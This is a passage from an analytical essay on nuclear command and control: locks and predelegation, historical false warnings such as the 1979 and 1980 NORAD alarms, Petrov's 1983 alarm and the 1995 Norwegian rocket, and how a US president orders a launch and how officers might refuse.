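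The last known American advance authority to use nuclear weapons also ended in 1992. However, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* (Los Angeles Times, March 1998) cites unnamed sources who said that some elements of predelegation still existed. Burr wrote in 2012 that it was still not public whether any survived. In December 2021 Congress passed a law requiring a new independent review of nuclear safety and security, after three decades in which the forces and their computers had changed a great deal.

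### The submarine B-59

The Soviet Union also had trouble controlling weapons far from headquarters. In October 1962 it sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On October 27 American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know about the torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the air was foul and hot, and the batteries were running down.

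Common Dreams (2014) gives the popular version. Fearing that war had begun, the captain and the political officer voted to fire the nuclear torpedo. The rules required the top three officers to agree, but the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused, preventing a nuclear war.

The witnesses' accounts differ. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer aboard B-59, recalled the captain, Valentin Savitsky, losing his temper and ordering the torpedo made ready. Orlov said Savitsky then calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface, but he described no formal vote. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, doubted that Savitsky had come near to firing. Arkhipov's own later account said the worst moment came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, shining searchlights and firing close by, and a captain could easily have thought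 he was under attack.

Even the rules for using the torpedo are uncertain. Only Moscow seems to have had formal authority to order its use, but Ketov remembered a senior officer telling the captains before they sailed that they could fire it if an attack holed the hull. If he was right, an order to fire might have counted as authorised.

Because the accounts conflict, it is impossible to say how close B-59 came to firing, and the story of one man's veto has probably been shaped partly by retelling. The accounts agree much more on who controlled the weapon. None mentions a code from Moscow that the crew would have needed. Whatever Savitsky intended, in practice he and the officers beside him made the decision on October 27. Arkhipov, the submarine group's chief of staff, was there partly by chance, since he could have been travelling in another boat.

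### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991 the Soviet government itself split, a different problem from that of B-59, whose crew had lost touch with the government. On August 18 senior officials, including the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea and cut his telephones. This also cut off the officers who carried his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorising a launch. They took it back to Moscow the next day. Yazov had a second briefcase, and the chief of the general staff had a third.

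For about three days, the man with formal authority to order a nuclear launch had no means of doing so, and a man trying to overthrow him held part of those means. Western specialists have argued that the general staff could have sent launch orders itself. According to later reports, the commanders of the air force, the navy and the strategic rocket forces privately agreed not to carry out a nuclear order from the plotters.

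Nobody is known to have tried to give such an order, and the coup was about who would rule the Soviet Union, a question nuclear weapons could hardly have settled. Lewis and colleagues still included it among their close calls. The commanders' agreement resembles James Schlesinger's instruction to the military in Nixon's last days. In both cases senior men improvised a check they had no legal authority to impose, and it seems to have made things safer. But three generals could also agree to ignore a legitimate president, and no lock would stop them if the general staff held the codes.

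### Britain, France and Pakistan

Britain chose to trust its officers. A British missile submarine can fire without a code from ashore, although several of the crew must act together. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs, withdrawn in 1998, had used a simple key rather than a coded lock. In the 1960s the Royal Navy opposed stronger controls, arguing that it was wrong to suggest senior officers might defy clear orders. Each submarine also carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. This is close to predelegation, and it relies heavily on the captain to judge whether any government is left. Britain defends the arrangement by arguing that a small force with one submarine on patrol could lose its whole deterrent if lost communications disabled the missiles.

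French officials describe a much more centralised system. In their account, set out in *France* (Pelopidas, 2019), only the president can order nuclear use, a separate branch of the military police answering to the defence minister guards the warheads, and releasing them requires two people. Bruno Tertrais, whom Pelopidas quotes, says that no French weapon can detonate without a code and that, unlike their American counterparts, French submarine commanders "have never been able, technically, to launch armed missiles on their own".

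Pelopidas objects that outsiders have almost no way to check this, though he does not say it is false. France has no freedom of information act, and since 2008 its law has allowed the government to keep nuclear documents secret forever. The people who describe the system have a duty to protect it. They also need to convince enemies that the weapons will work and the public that they are safe, and admitting faults would help with neither. He thinks their statements may be accurate but are certainly incomplete. American history supports him, since a 1970 government statement that Minuteman missiles had coded locks could have been accurate and still left out the important part.

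In Pakistan the main fear has been theft or an insider with extremist sympathies. A military body, the Strategic Plans Division, guards the warheads and missiles, which are stored separately, and screens the staff. Officials say the country has two-person rules and has developed its own coded locks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States paid for training and security equipment, but the two governments did not share lock designs. American officials worried that sharing them could break the law or expose U.S. secrets, and Pakistani officers suspected that American locks might let the United States disable Pakistan's weapons.

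No outsider has verified Pakistan's locks either. Separate storage is probably the stronger safeguard, since it does not depend on one device, but it works only until the warheads leave storage. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range missile intended to stop Indian armoured forces. To do that, it would have to be near the front and ready early. Pakistan says its central authority would keep control of the missile, but placing it there raises the same concern that American officials had in 1962 about front-line commanders with nuclear weapons.

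### A missile fired by mistake

In March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile without a nuclear warhead into Pakistan. It flew more than 100 kilometres into the country and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly, and at first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022, after an inquiry, it said that departures from standard procedures had caused the launch, and dismissed three officers. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between the two militaries and asked for a joint investigation, which India refused.

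India fired a missile at a nuclear-armed neighbour without anyone having decided to, and its own inquiry concluded that people had not followed the rules. This was not a failure of nuclear control, and a nuclear weapon would have had other safeguards, but it is strong evidence that procedures can fail. Pakistan could not have known for certain what warhead the missile carried while it was in the air. It held back, perhaps because one missile on a quiet day did not look like the start of a war. The same launch during a crisis could have looked quite different.

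### How far control has converged

In the United States, the gap between formal and actual control is much narrower than it was in 1960. At that time, an allied pilot or a missile crew could probably have used a US weapon without permission. Today they would need a code that they receive only with an order to use the weapon. These codes also make it harder to steal a usable weapon. There is less evidence about the other nuclear states. Britain has knowingly left actual control with its submarine crews, while France and Pakistan say they have tight control, which outsiders cannot verify.

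Even American control is likely to loosen in a war. War on the Rocks argues that the safeguards concentrate on preventing unauthorised use before a president has authorised any, and that the danger of an unauthorised launch would be greater after a first limited strike. Fighting requires flexibility, and headquarters under attack may lose contact with units that are already armed and ready. This argument is untested, because two nuclear states have never fought a nuclear war, but Lemnitzer had the same situation in mind when he objected to the locks. A president who wanted to be sure that orders would still be carried out would have a strong reason to release codes early.

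## False warnings of attack

Locks and codes cannot stop a launch that a leader orders because of a false warning, and warning systems have often reported attacks that were not happening. An alarm that a duty officer dismisses within a minute is very different from one that reaches a president, though some writers treat both as moments when the world nearly ended. A six-stage scale makes the cases easier to compare.

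1. Warning generated: a sensor or computer reports an attack.
2. Warning passed up: the report reaches a higher command.
3. Forces readied: crews prepare weapons, bombers or command aircraft for war.
4. Leader told: someone who can order a launch learns of the warning.
5. Launch considered: that leader weighs a nuclear response.
6. Launch ordered.

No known false warning has reached the sixth stage. The stages can come in a different order, and an alarm can skip one. The scale measures how far an alarm got. The probability of a launch also depends on how convincing the warning was and how much the two sides feared each other at the time.

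| Alarm | Cause | Duration | Furthest known stage | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 1962 | Test data and a passing satellite | Minutes | Passed up | No explosion at the predicted time |
| November 9, 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | 6 to 8 minutes | Forces readied | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| June 3, 1980 | Faulty computer chip | About 32 minutes | Forces readied | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
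| September 26, 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | Minutes | Passed up | An officer's judgement, and no sign of missiles on radar |
| January 25, 1995 | Research rocket | Under half an hour | Leader told | The rocket's course led away from Russia |

### Routine alarms

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the best public count of American alarms. It describes three levels of emergency telephone conference. Duty officers at the main command posts hold a missile display conference to discuss ambiguous data. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command responsible for missile warning, thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior officers and starts measures to help forces survive. The last level, a missile attack conference, brings in the president, but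 nobody had convened one by October 1980.

In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 more to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate threats. Possible threats therefore came up about every five days on average in 1979 and more than twice a week in early 1980. Many of these alarms occurred because satellites have to be sensitive enough to detect every missile launch, so they also pick up natural sources of infrared light that look similar. Computers and communications equipment also produced false data, perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no record of those failures.

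Only four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. One was on October 3, 1979, when a radar on the West Coast indicated that a missile from a submarine was about to land off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. William Odom, the military assistant to the president's national security adviser, joined the conference call at four in the morning and described it the same day in a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). He found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

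Odom thought that, strictly speaking, the duty officer should have brought the defense secretary and other senior officials into the call. The officer considered it, but no second radar had confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom added that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but the president would have had only uncertain data.

In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of their training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had worked correctly, and the officers had to judge what the launch meant.

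This record can be reassuring, since officers sorted through thousands of ambiguous signals and never escalated one to a missile attack conference. But a person who dismisses an alarm every few days may come to expect the next one to be false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter in 1980 that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from causing anyone to ignore a real one. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning system failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to alert measures.

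### Test data in 1962 and 1979

Warning radars produced their first serious errors while they were still new. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (Burr, 2012), a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon in October 1960, and the system reported a missile attack. Officers soon realised the mistake.

A more dangerous alarm came on October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety* that the operators of a New Jersey radar that had recently been turned to watch Cuba told NORAD that a missile was about to strike near Tampa, Florida. No explosion followed, and the operators then discovered that a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. The warning was passed up the chain of command but went no further, partly because the missile was expected to land too soon for anyone to do much.

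Test data caused another alarm on November 9, 1979. Screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a huge Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. NORAD had been testing software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but Burr calls that a distortion. Investigators tried for months to reproduce the failure but could not. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

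The simulated data went out for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Brown put the time at less than six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

The alarm ended because the sensors showed no attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. The satellites showed no launches either. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD, and they noticed anomalies within a minute. Independent sources of warning were meant to allow this kind of check,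 and Brown concluded that the system had worked as designed.

Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces prepared to fight. Brown told Carter in a memo, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), that no aircraft with nuclear weapons were activated and no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown's account is more credible for being secret and written soon after the event, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for. Either way, the alarm reached the third stage, because the command plane took off, but the danger depended more on whether the missile crews had begun to prepare.

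The best-known story about this alarm comes from Robert Gates, who was then on the White House staff. He later wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, with a telephone call at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Odom called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats the story and adds that Brzezinski meant to recommend immediate retaliation.

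If the story is accurate, it is the strongest evidence that an American false alarm nearly led an adviser to recommend a launch to a president. Carter would still have had to agree, and Brzezinski had asked for confirmation before calling him. But Gates was retelling, in a 1996 memoir, what Brzezinski had told him, and he may have linked the story to the wrong alarm. The story fits the alarm of June 3, 1980 at least as well as the November one. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Odom listened to that night's conference, and the screens showed numbers such as 220 and 2,020.

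Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter five days after the November alarm. His message, quoted in a note to Odom's *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, objected to the alarm and to reports that nobody had told the president or the defense secretary about it. Odom dismissed the complaint as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, took it more seriously, writing that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

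The alarm was more foreseeable than Brown's praise for the system suggests. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for its tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After November, NORAD began warning everyone concerned before it connected test computers to the main system, and in September 1980 it opened a separate test centre.

### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so a message meant to report no missiles could report two, 200 or 2,020. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed nothing wrong. Its officers had no display of what they were sending to the other command posts.

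On May 28 the fault produced a report of 2,020 missiles. The report lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. The June 3 alarm lasted longer. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), gives most of the timings.

Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Within two minutes, the command's controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, although NORAD reported no sign of missiles. Six minutes after the first report, the screens showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screens also began to show an attack, and they soon showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

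By then the officers at every command post believed that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack and differed between command posts. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling one also triggered preparations for war. In the Pacific, crews readied the regional commander's airborne command post for take-off, and it took off even after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. Normal accident theory would lead one to expect such unintended effects from a step meant to calm the system. The alarm ended 32 minutes after it began.

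Engineers then added a program to catch the error. On June 6, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, the error appeared again and the new program did not stop it. Bomber crews started their engines for the second time in four days. This time NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the data, and officers did not raise the alarm to the level of a threat assessment conference, as Odom noted in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

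Officials disagreed about how serious the June alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war. In a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the NORAD computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct part in decisions to retaliate. Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious". The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

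These judgements can be reconciled, because starting a bomber's engines is still far from starting a war. It can even reduce the pressure on a president, because bombers that can escape an attack do not have to be used at once, and their crews can be called back. Land-based missiles can neither escape an attack nor be recalled. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the crews of these missiles received preliminary launch warnings in both 1979 and 1980, which Hart and Goldwater do not mention. The crews would still have needed an authenticated order to fire, and nobody had begun to discuss one.

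Preparations can also alarm the other side. Reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert, respond in kind, and start a chain reaction. An unnamed American defense official could say only that he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. The two governments had a way to warn each other. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) describes a protocol on emergency nuclear messages that they signed in 1976 and that may have stayed secret until 2013. Such a message would have helped only if it arrived within minutes.

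The fixes were thorough. NORAD changed the line-checking message so it no longer looked like an attack warning. It installed a display of what it was sending, and the command posts kept a voice line open to compare what they saw. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) describes new rules under which Strategic Air Command would not ready its forces until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in a warning or the sensors themselves reported an attack. The work on the 46-cent chip, the test procedures and a test centre together cost more than $16 million.

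Brown later reported that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the GAO blamed wider problems of poor management and inadequate computers. Hart and Goldwater complained that the military had to buy missile-warning computers under the same procedures as payroll computers. In 1985 the GAO found that false events were still occurring.

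Odom also wanted a change in strategy. His *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* compared American war plans with those of Germany and Russia in 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He argued for forces and leaders that could survive even a very large attack and respond when the president chose, without depending on the five or ten minutes of warning that NORAD could provide. This would reduce the danger from any false alarms that better computers failed to prevent.

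### Petrov and the satellite alarm

In the early hours of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. An alarm sounded, and the computer reported one American missile, then four more. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

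Petrov doubted the warning because his training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and because nothing else had confirmed the launches. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he could not be sure. The usual explanation is that a satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of missile engines.

In the alarming version of the story, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Sweeney's newspaper article *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022), for example, says one man "may have saved the world". *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an essay from the PIR Center, a Russian institute, questions the story and says Western media have told it in this form since 1993.

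Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, believes Petrov's account of that night and thinks he made a good decision under stress. But Podvig argues on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the popular version of the story misunderstands Soviet war plans. He says Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, whereas people assume that the Soviet Union, like the United States, had an option to launch on warning. In the 1980s the country was moving towards launching while an attack was under way, but that plan also required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before any launch.

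Podvig also says that Petrov did not hold the warning back, because the computer sent its alarm up automatically. Petrov added his opinion that the alarm was wrong. At least three higher levels would have assessed it: the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and then the General Staff. If all of them had believed the alarm, they and the political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which would have enabled the forces to retaliate, and then waited for explosions.

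This is a strong argument against the claim that one man's word alone prevented a launch, but it is weaker as proof that there was no danger. Podvig describes how the system was supposed to work, and senior officers who believed that missiles were minutes away might not have followed the plan. He is certain that someone would have recognised the alarm as false at some stage, but also writes that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the warning. A preliminary command would have been a large step, because it would have removed one of the barriers to a launch during a very tense autumn.

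The alarm reached the second stage. There is no public evidence that forces prepared for war, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, did not know about the alarm at the time. Little is publicly known about what changed afterwards. According to Podvig, the defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. The designers had been especially proud that computers, not people, made the assessment. Podvig also says that false alarms happened all the time and that the Soviet Union seems to have had its own accident with training data in the 1970s.

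### How frightened was Moscow?

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held its nuclear exercise Able Archer. No Soviet sensor is known to have reported missiles during it, so the exercise did not reach even the first stage of the scale. The dispute is about whether Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, and whether they might have struck first.

The main evidence that the fear was real is a secret 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on intelligence. The government released the review in 2015. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports the board's conclusion that the United States "may have inadvertently" put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board had found unusual military activity. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer,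 described photographs of fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany in an account quoted in Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Soviet aircraft there had already stopped routine flying for a week.

The exercise may have looked different from earlier ones. The National Security Archive (2013) found at least four new elements in it. Soviet intelligence relied on a computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* reports the board's concern that the illness and death of successive Soviet leaders had left the authority to use nuclear weapons in doubt.

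Others saw less danger in the same events. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts described an elaborate Soviet reaction to the exercise, including aircraft at heightened readiness in East Germany and Poland, but judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet-bloc intelligence knew it was watching an exercise.

Both sides accept that some Soviet forces went on alert, but they disagree about why. Armed fighters on an airfield could reflect terror in Moscow or ordinary caution, since a large exercise would be good cover for an attack. The board itself hedged with "may have". The photographs show what commanders in East Germany did, which is poor evidence of what a dying leader in Moscow thought. Able Archer is therefore evidence that each side could badly misjudge the other's fears, but only weak evidence that a launch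 was near. It is still a reason for concern about the warning systems, because the officers above Petrov might have found his alarm easier to believe if it had come during the exercise.

### A research rocket in 1995

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile fired from an American submarine. Even a single missile could have been the start of a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could have blinded its radars.

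The warning went to the General Staff and then to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes operators could tell that the rocket would not land in Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, about 24 minutes after launch. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

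This alarm reached the fourth stage, further than any other known false warning, even though no equipment had failed. The radar accurately tracked a real rocket, and a notice lost in an office was enough for the warning to reach a president.

It is much less clear that Yeltsin considered a launch. His remark shows that he used the briefcase, but a president can use it to talk to military commanders as well as to authorise a strike. If Russia in 1995 still followed the Soviet rules that Podvig describes, officers would have waited for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before firing, and Yeltsin could have approved at most a preliminary command based on a radar track. An attack was also hard to believe because the Cold War was over and Moscow and Washington were on fairly good terms.

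In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data. The centre never opened, so a Russian officer with a question about an unexpected rocket would still have had to rely on a launch notice reaching the right person.

### Hawaii, 2018

On the morning of January 13, 2018, people in Hawaii received an emergency message on their phones about an incoming ballistic missile. It told them to take shelter and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real warning, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. Afterward, the agency required two people to send such an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance.

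The mistaken Hawaii alert never entered the nuclear chain of command. Military sensors had detected nothing, and officers could confirm this within minutes. The alert shows how a poorly designed procedure can frighten a million people, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a launch. The main concern would be a similar message during a crisis, which a foreign government or a leader watching the news might take as a sign that war had begun.

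### Which alarms came near a launch

No leader is known to have considered ordering a launch in response to any of these alarms. Tertrais judged that the technical incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", which fits most of them. The June 1980 alarms are among the weakest examples of a near-launch, though they are often described as an escape from disaster. The screens showed an incoherent attack, including missiles that had supposedly landed without destroying anything, and officers disbelieved it within minutes.

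The November 1979 alarm is a stronger case because the screens showed an attack that someone had designed to look real. If Gates's story is about that alarm, a senior adviser believed the attack was real and was a minute from calling the president. Even then, a safeguard that engineers had built for this purpose ended the alarm with several steps still remaining before a launch.

Petrov's alarm was probably further from a launch than its reputation suggests, but how close it came is less certain than for the American alarms. Outsiders can check Brown's account against other memos and a Senate report, whereas for the Soviet alarm they have Petrov's memories, a few semi-official histories and Podvig's reconstruction of the procedures. If that reconstruction is right, the alarm was further from a launch than the one in November 1979. But frightened generals might not have followed the procedures,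 in which case it could have been closer to a launch than the reconstruction suggests.

No known false warning has combined a convincing picture of an attack, a leader who heard about it in time to act, and a crisis that made an attack seem likely. The 1995 alarm went furthest, but it came in the calmest political conditions. The 1962 alarm came at a far worse moment, but it lasted only minutes and did not get far. Officers have shown many times that they can dismiss a warning when they have no reason to expect a war, but they have seldom had to do so during a crisis. The good record therefore provides the least evidence about the kind of alarm that would matter most, one that combines all three conditions.

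## Who can order a launch, and in how much time

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. This is true even when there has been no warning of an attack and the president wants to strike first. If a convincing false alarm reached the White House during a crisis, the outcome would depend on what the president decided within minutes.

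### How one person came to hold the decision

President Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. Knight-Boyle traces it to the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". Truman took control on August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had reported that a third bomb would soon be ready, and the chief of staff replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

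Sole authority became formal policy in September 1948, when the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30. The conclusions left the use of atomic weapons in war to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". Truman wanted to restrain eager generals, but the usual justification for the rule later became the need to order a launch quickly. Bruce Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that the government established the launch procedure in the early 1960s because ballistic missiles could by then arrive in 30 minutes, or 15 if a submarine fired them.

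Presidents would not share the decision with allies either. Truman repeatedly refused to give Britain a written promise of consultation. Eisenhower agreed in 1958 to procedures for a joint decision with Britain, but they depended on the circumstances at the time.

The president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment", according to the Department of Defense's 2024 report on employment guidance, the president's instructions for planning nuclear use. The legal basis is weaker than this wording suggests. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, points out that no American statute specifies who may order a nuclear strike. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president transfer weapons to the armed forces but did not cover orders to use them. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war. President Kennedy said in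 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, but that "history had given him this power".

### When the military wakes the president

Peter Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes the president from cases where the president wakes the military. Planners built the launch system mainly for the first kind, in which sensors have indicated an attack.

Officers would bring increasingly senior people into an emergency telephone conference. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably add the president at once. If the president wanted to discuss nuclear options, the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre would convene a formal decision conference, and the head of Strategic Command would probably explain the options.

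A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a case that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike plans. Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too complicated, and planners reduced it to a list that a former aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The command centre then sends the forces a message of about 150 characters, which includes the unlocking codes.

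Knight-Boyle and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, give these approximate times.

| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile from Russia | 30 minutes |
| Flight of a missile from a submarine near the coast | 15 minutes |
| President's time to decide | Under 10 minutes |
| Command centre sends the order | 1 minute |
| Land-based missiles fire after crews receive the order | As little as 2 minutes |
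| Submarine missiles are ready to fire | 15 minutes after the order |

Sending an order and firing the land-based missiles could take only about three minutes, so most of the attacking missile's half-hour flight goes on detecting the attack, assessing it and briefing the president. American radars might not pick up a missile from Russia until about ten minutes after its launch, so a president who waits for radar to confirm the satellite report could use up a third of the flight time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might get only six minutes to react to a radar signal, and doubted that anyone could think rationally under such pressure.

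The president does not have to launch. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could withstand an initial attack and still retaliate. Some analysts told the Congressional Research Service that a president's advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack, but Blair wrote in an article for the Arms Control Association that a president could become hostage to the procedure. No president has gone through the procedure during an apparent attack, so both views are largely guesses about how a person would behave under extreme pressure.

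A president who has full formal control of the weapons might also struggle to exercise it if he loses the card with the codes that identify him. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away Reagan's clothes with the card in them, and the FBI found it in a bin.

### When the president wakes the military

A president who wants to strike first has no deadline, because no missiles are on the way. The president would still have to contact a command centre and prove their identity. Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers there should respond to an unexplained order by asking for more information, not by saying "no". If the president wanted a strike that was not among the prepared options, planners would have to design it and lawyers would have to review it. They could prepare a small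 strike fairly quickly, but not one that needed hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives.

These delays depend on people choosing to slow down. The command centre would follow the same technical steps as in retaliation and could complete them just as fast. A president could avoid waiting for a new plan by picking a prepared one. Blair thought the emphasis on speed might allow a president to "railroad" commanders into an unprovoked first strike. Kehler's account of what officers would probably do is reassuring, but the procedure does not require it.

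### Legality, refusal and resignation

William Perry, secretary of defense in the 1990s, has confirmed that the secretary's role in a launch is mainly to advise, although many people believe the secretary has to approve it. A determined president could send an order without the secretary's help, according to Wellerstein.

The law is a stronger check. American troops must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, and a nuclear strike must satisfy the law of armed conflict. It must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. These tests leave a lot of room for argument. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff planner, told Knight-Boyle that killing seven million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. Someone would have to show the lawyers that the strike would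 save those Americans.

Lawyers review the plans in the president's book in advance, but they cannot know why a president might choose one. If an order came, the officers who received it would decide whether it was lawful. They are not lawyers, though they would probably have legal advice, and a court could rule only afterwards. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

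In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first congressional hearing on launch authority since 1976. A senator asked Kehler what would happen if a president ignored a military lawyer's advice that a launch order was illegal. Kehler replied that it would be a "very interesting constitutional situation". Senator Ed Markey said the country should not trust the generals to be a check on the president. *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (Singh, 2018), a study of the reform proposals, reports that the committee took no further legislative action.

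Refusal is most likely to work near the top of the chain of command, where officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command can see the warning data and ask the president questions. But disobeying a lawful order can bring five years in prison in peacetime and the death penalty in war, and the president can dismiss anyone who obstructs the order.

Refusals among missile crews would do much less. Votes from any two of a Minuteman squadron's five crews are enough to launch, so objectors would have to stop four crews from voting. If each officer independently had a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the squadron would still launch more than 99 per cent of the time. This design lets a squadron fire after an attack has destroyed some of its launch centres. A submarine launch reportedly needs four particular officers, so one refusal might stop that submarine from launching, but not other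 submarines.

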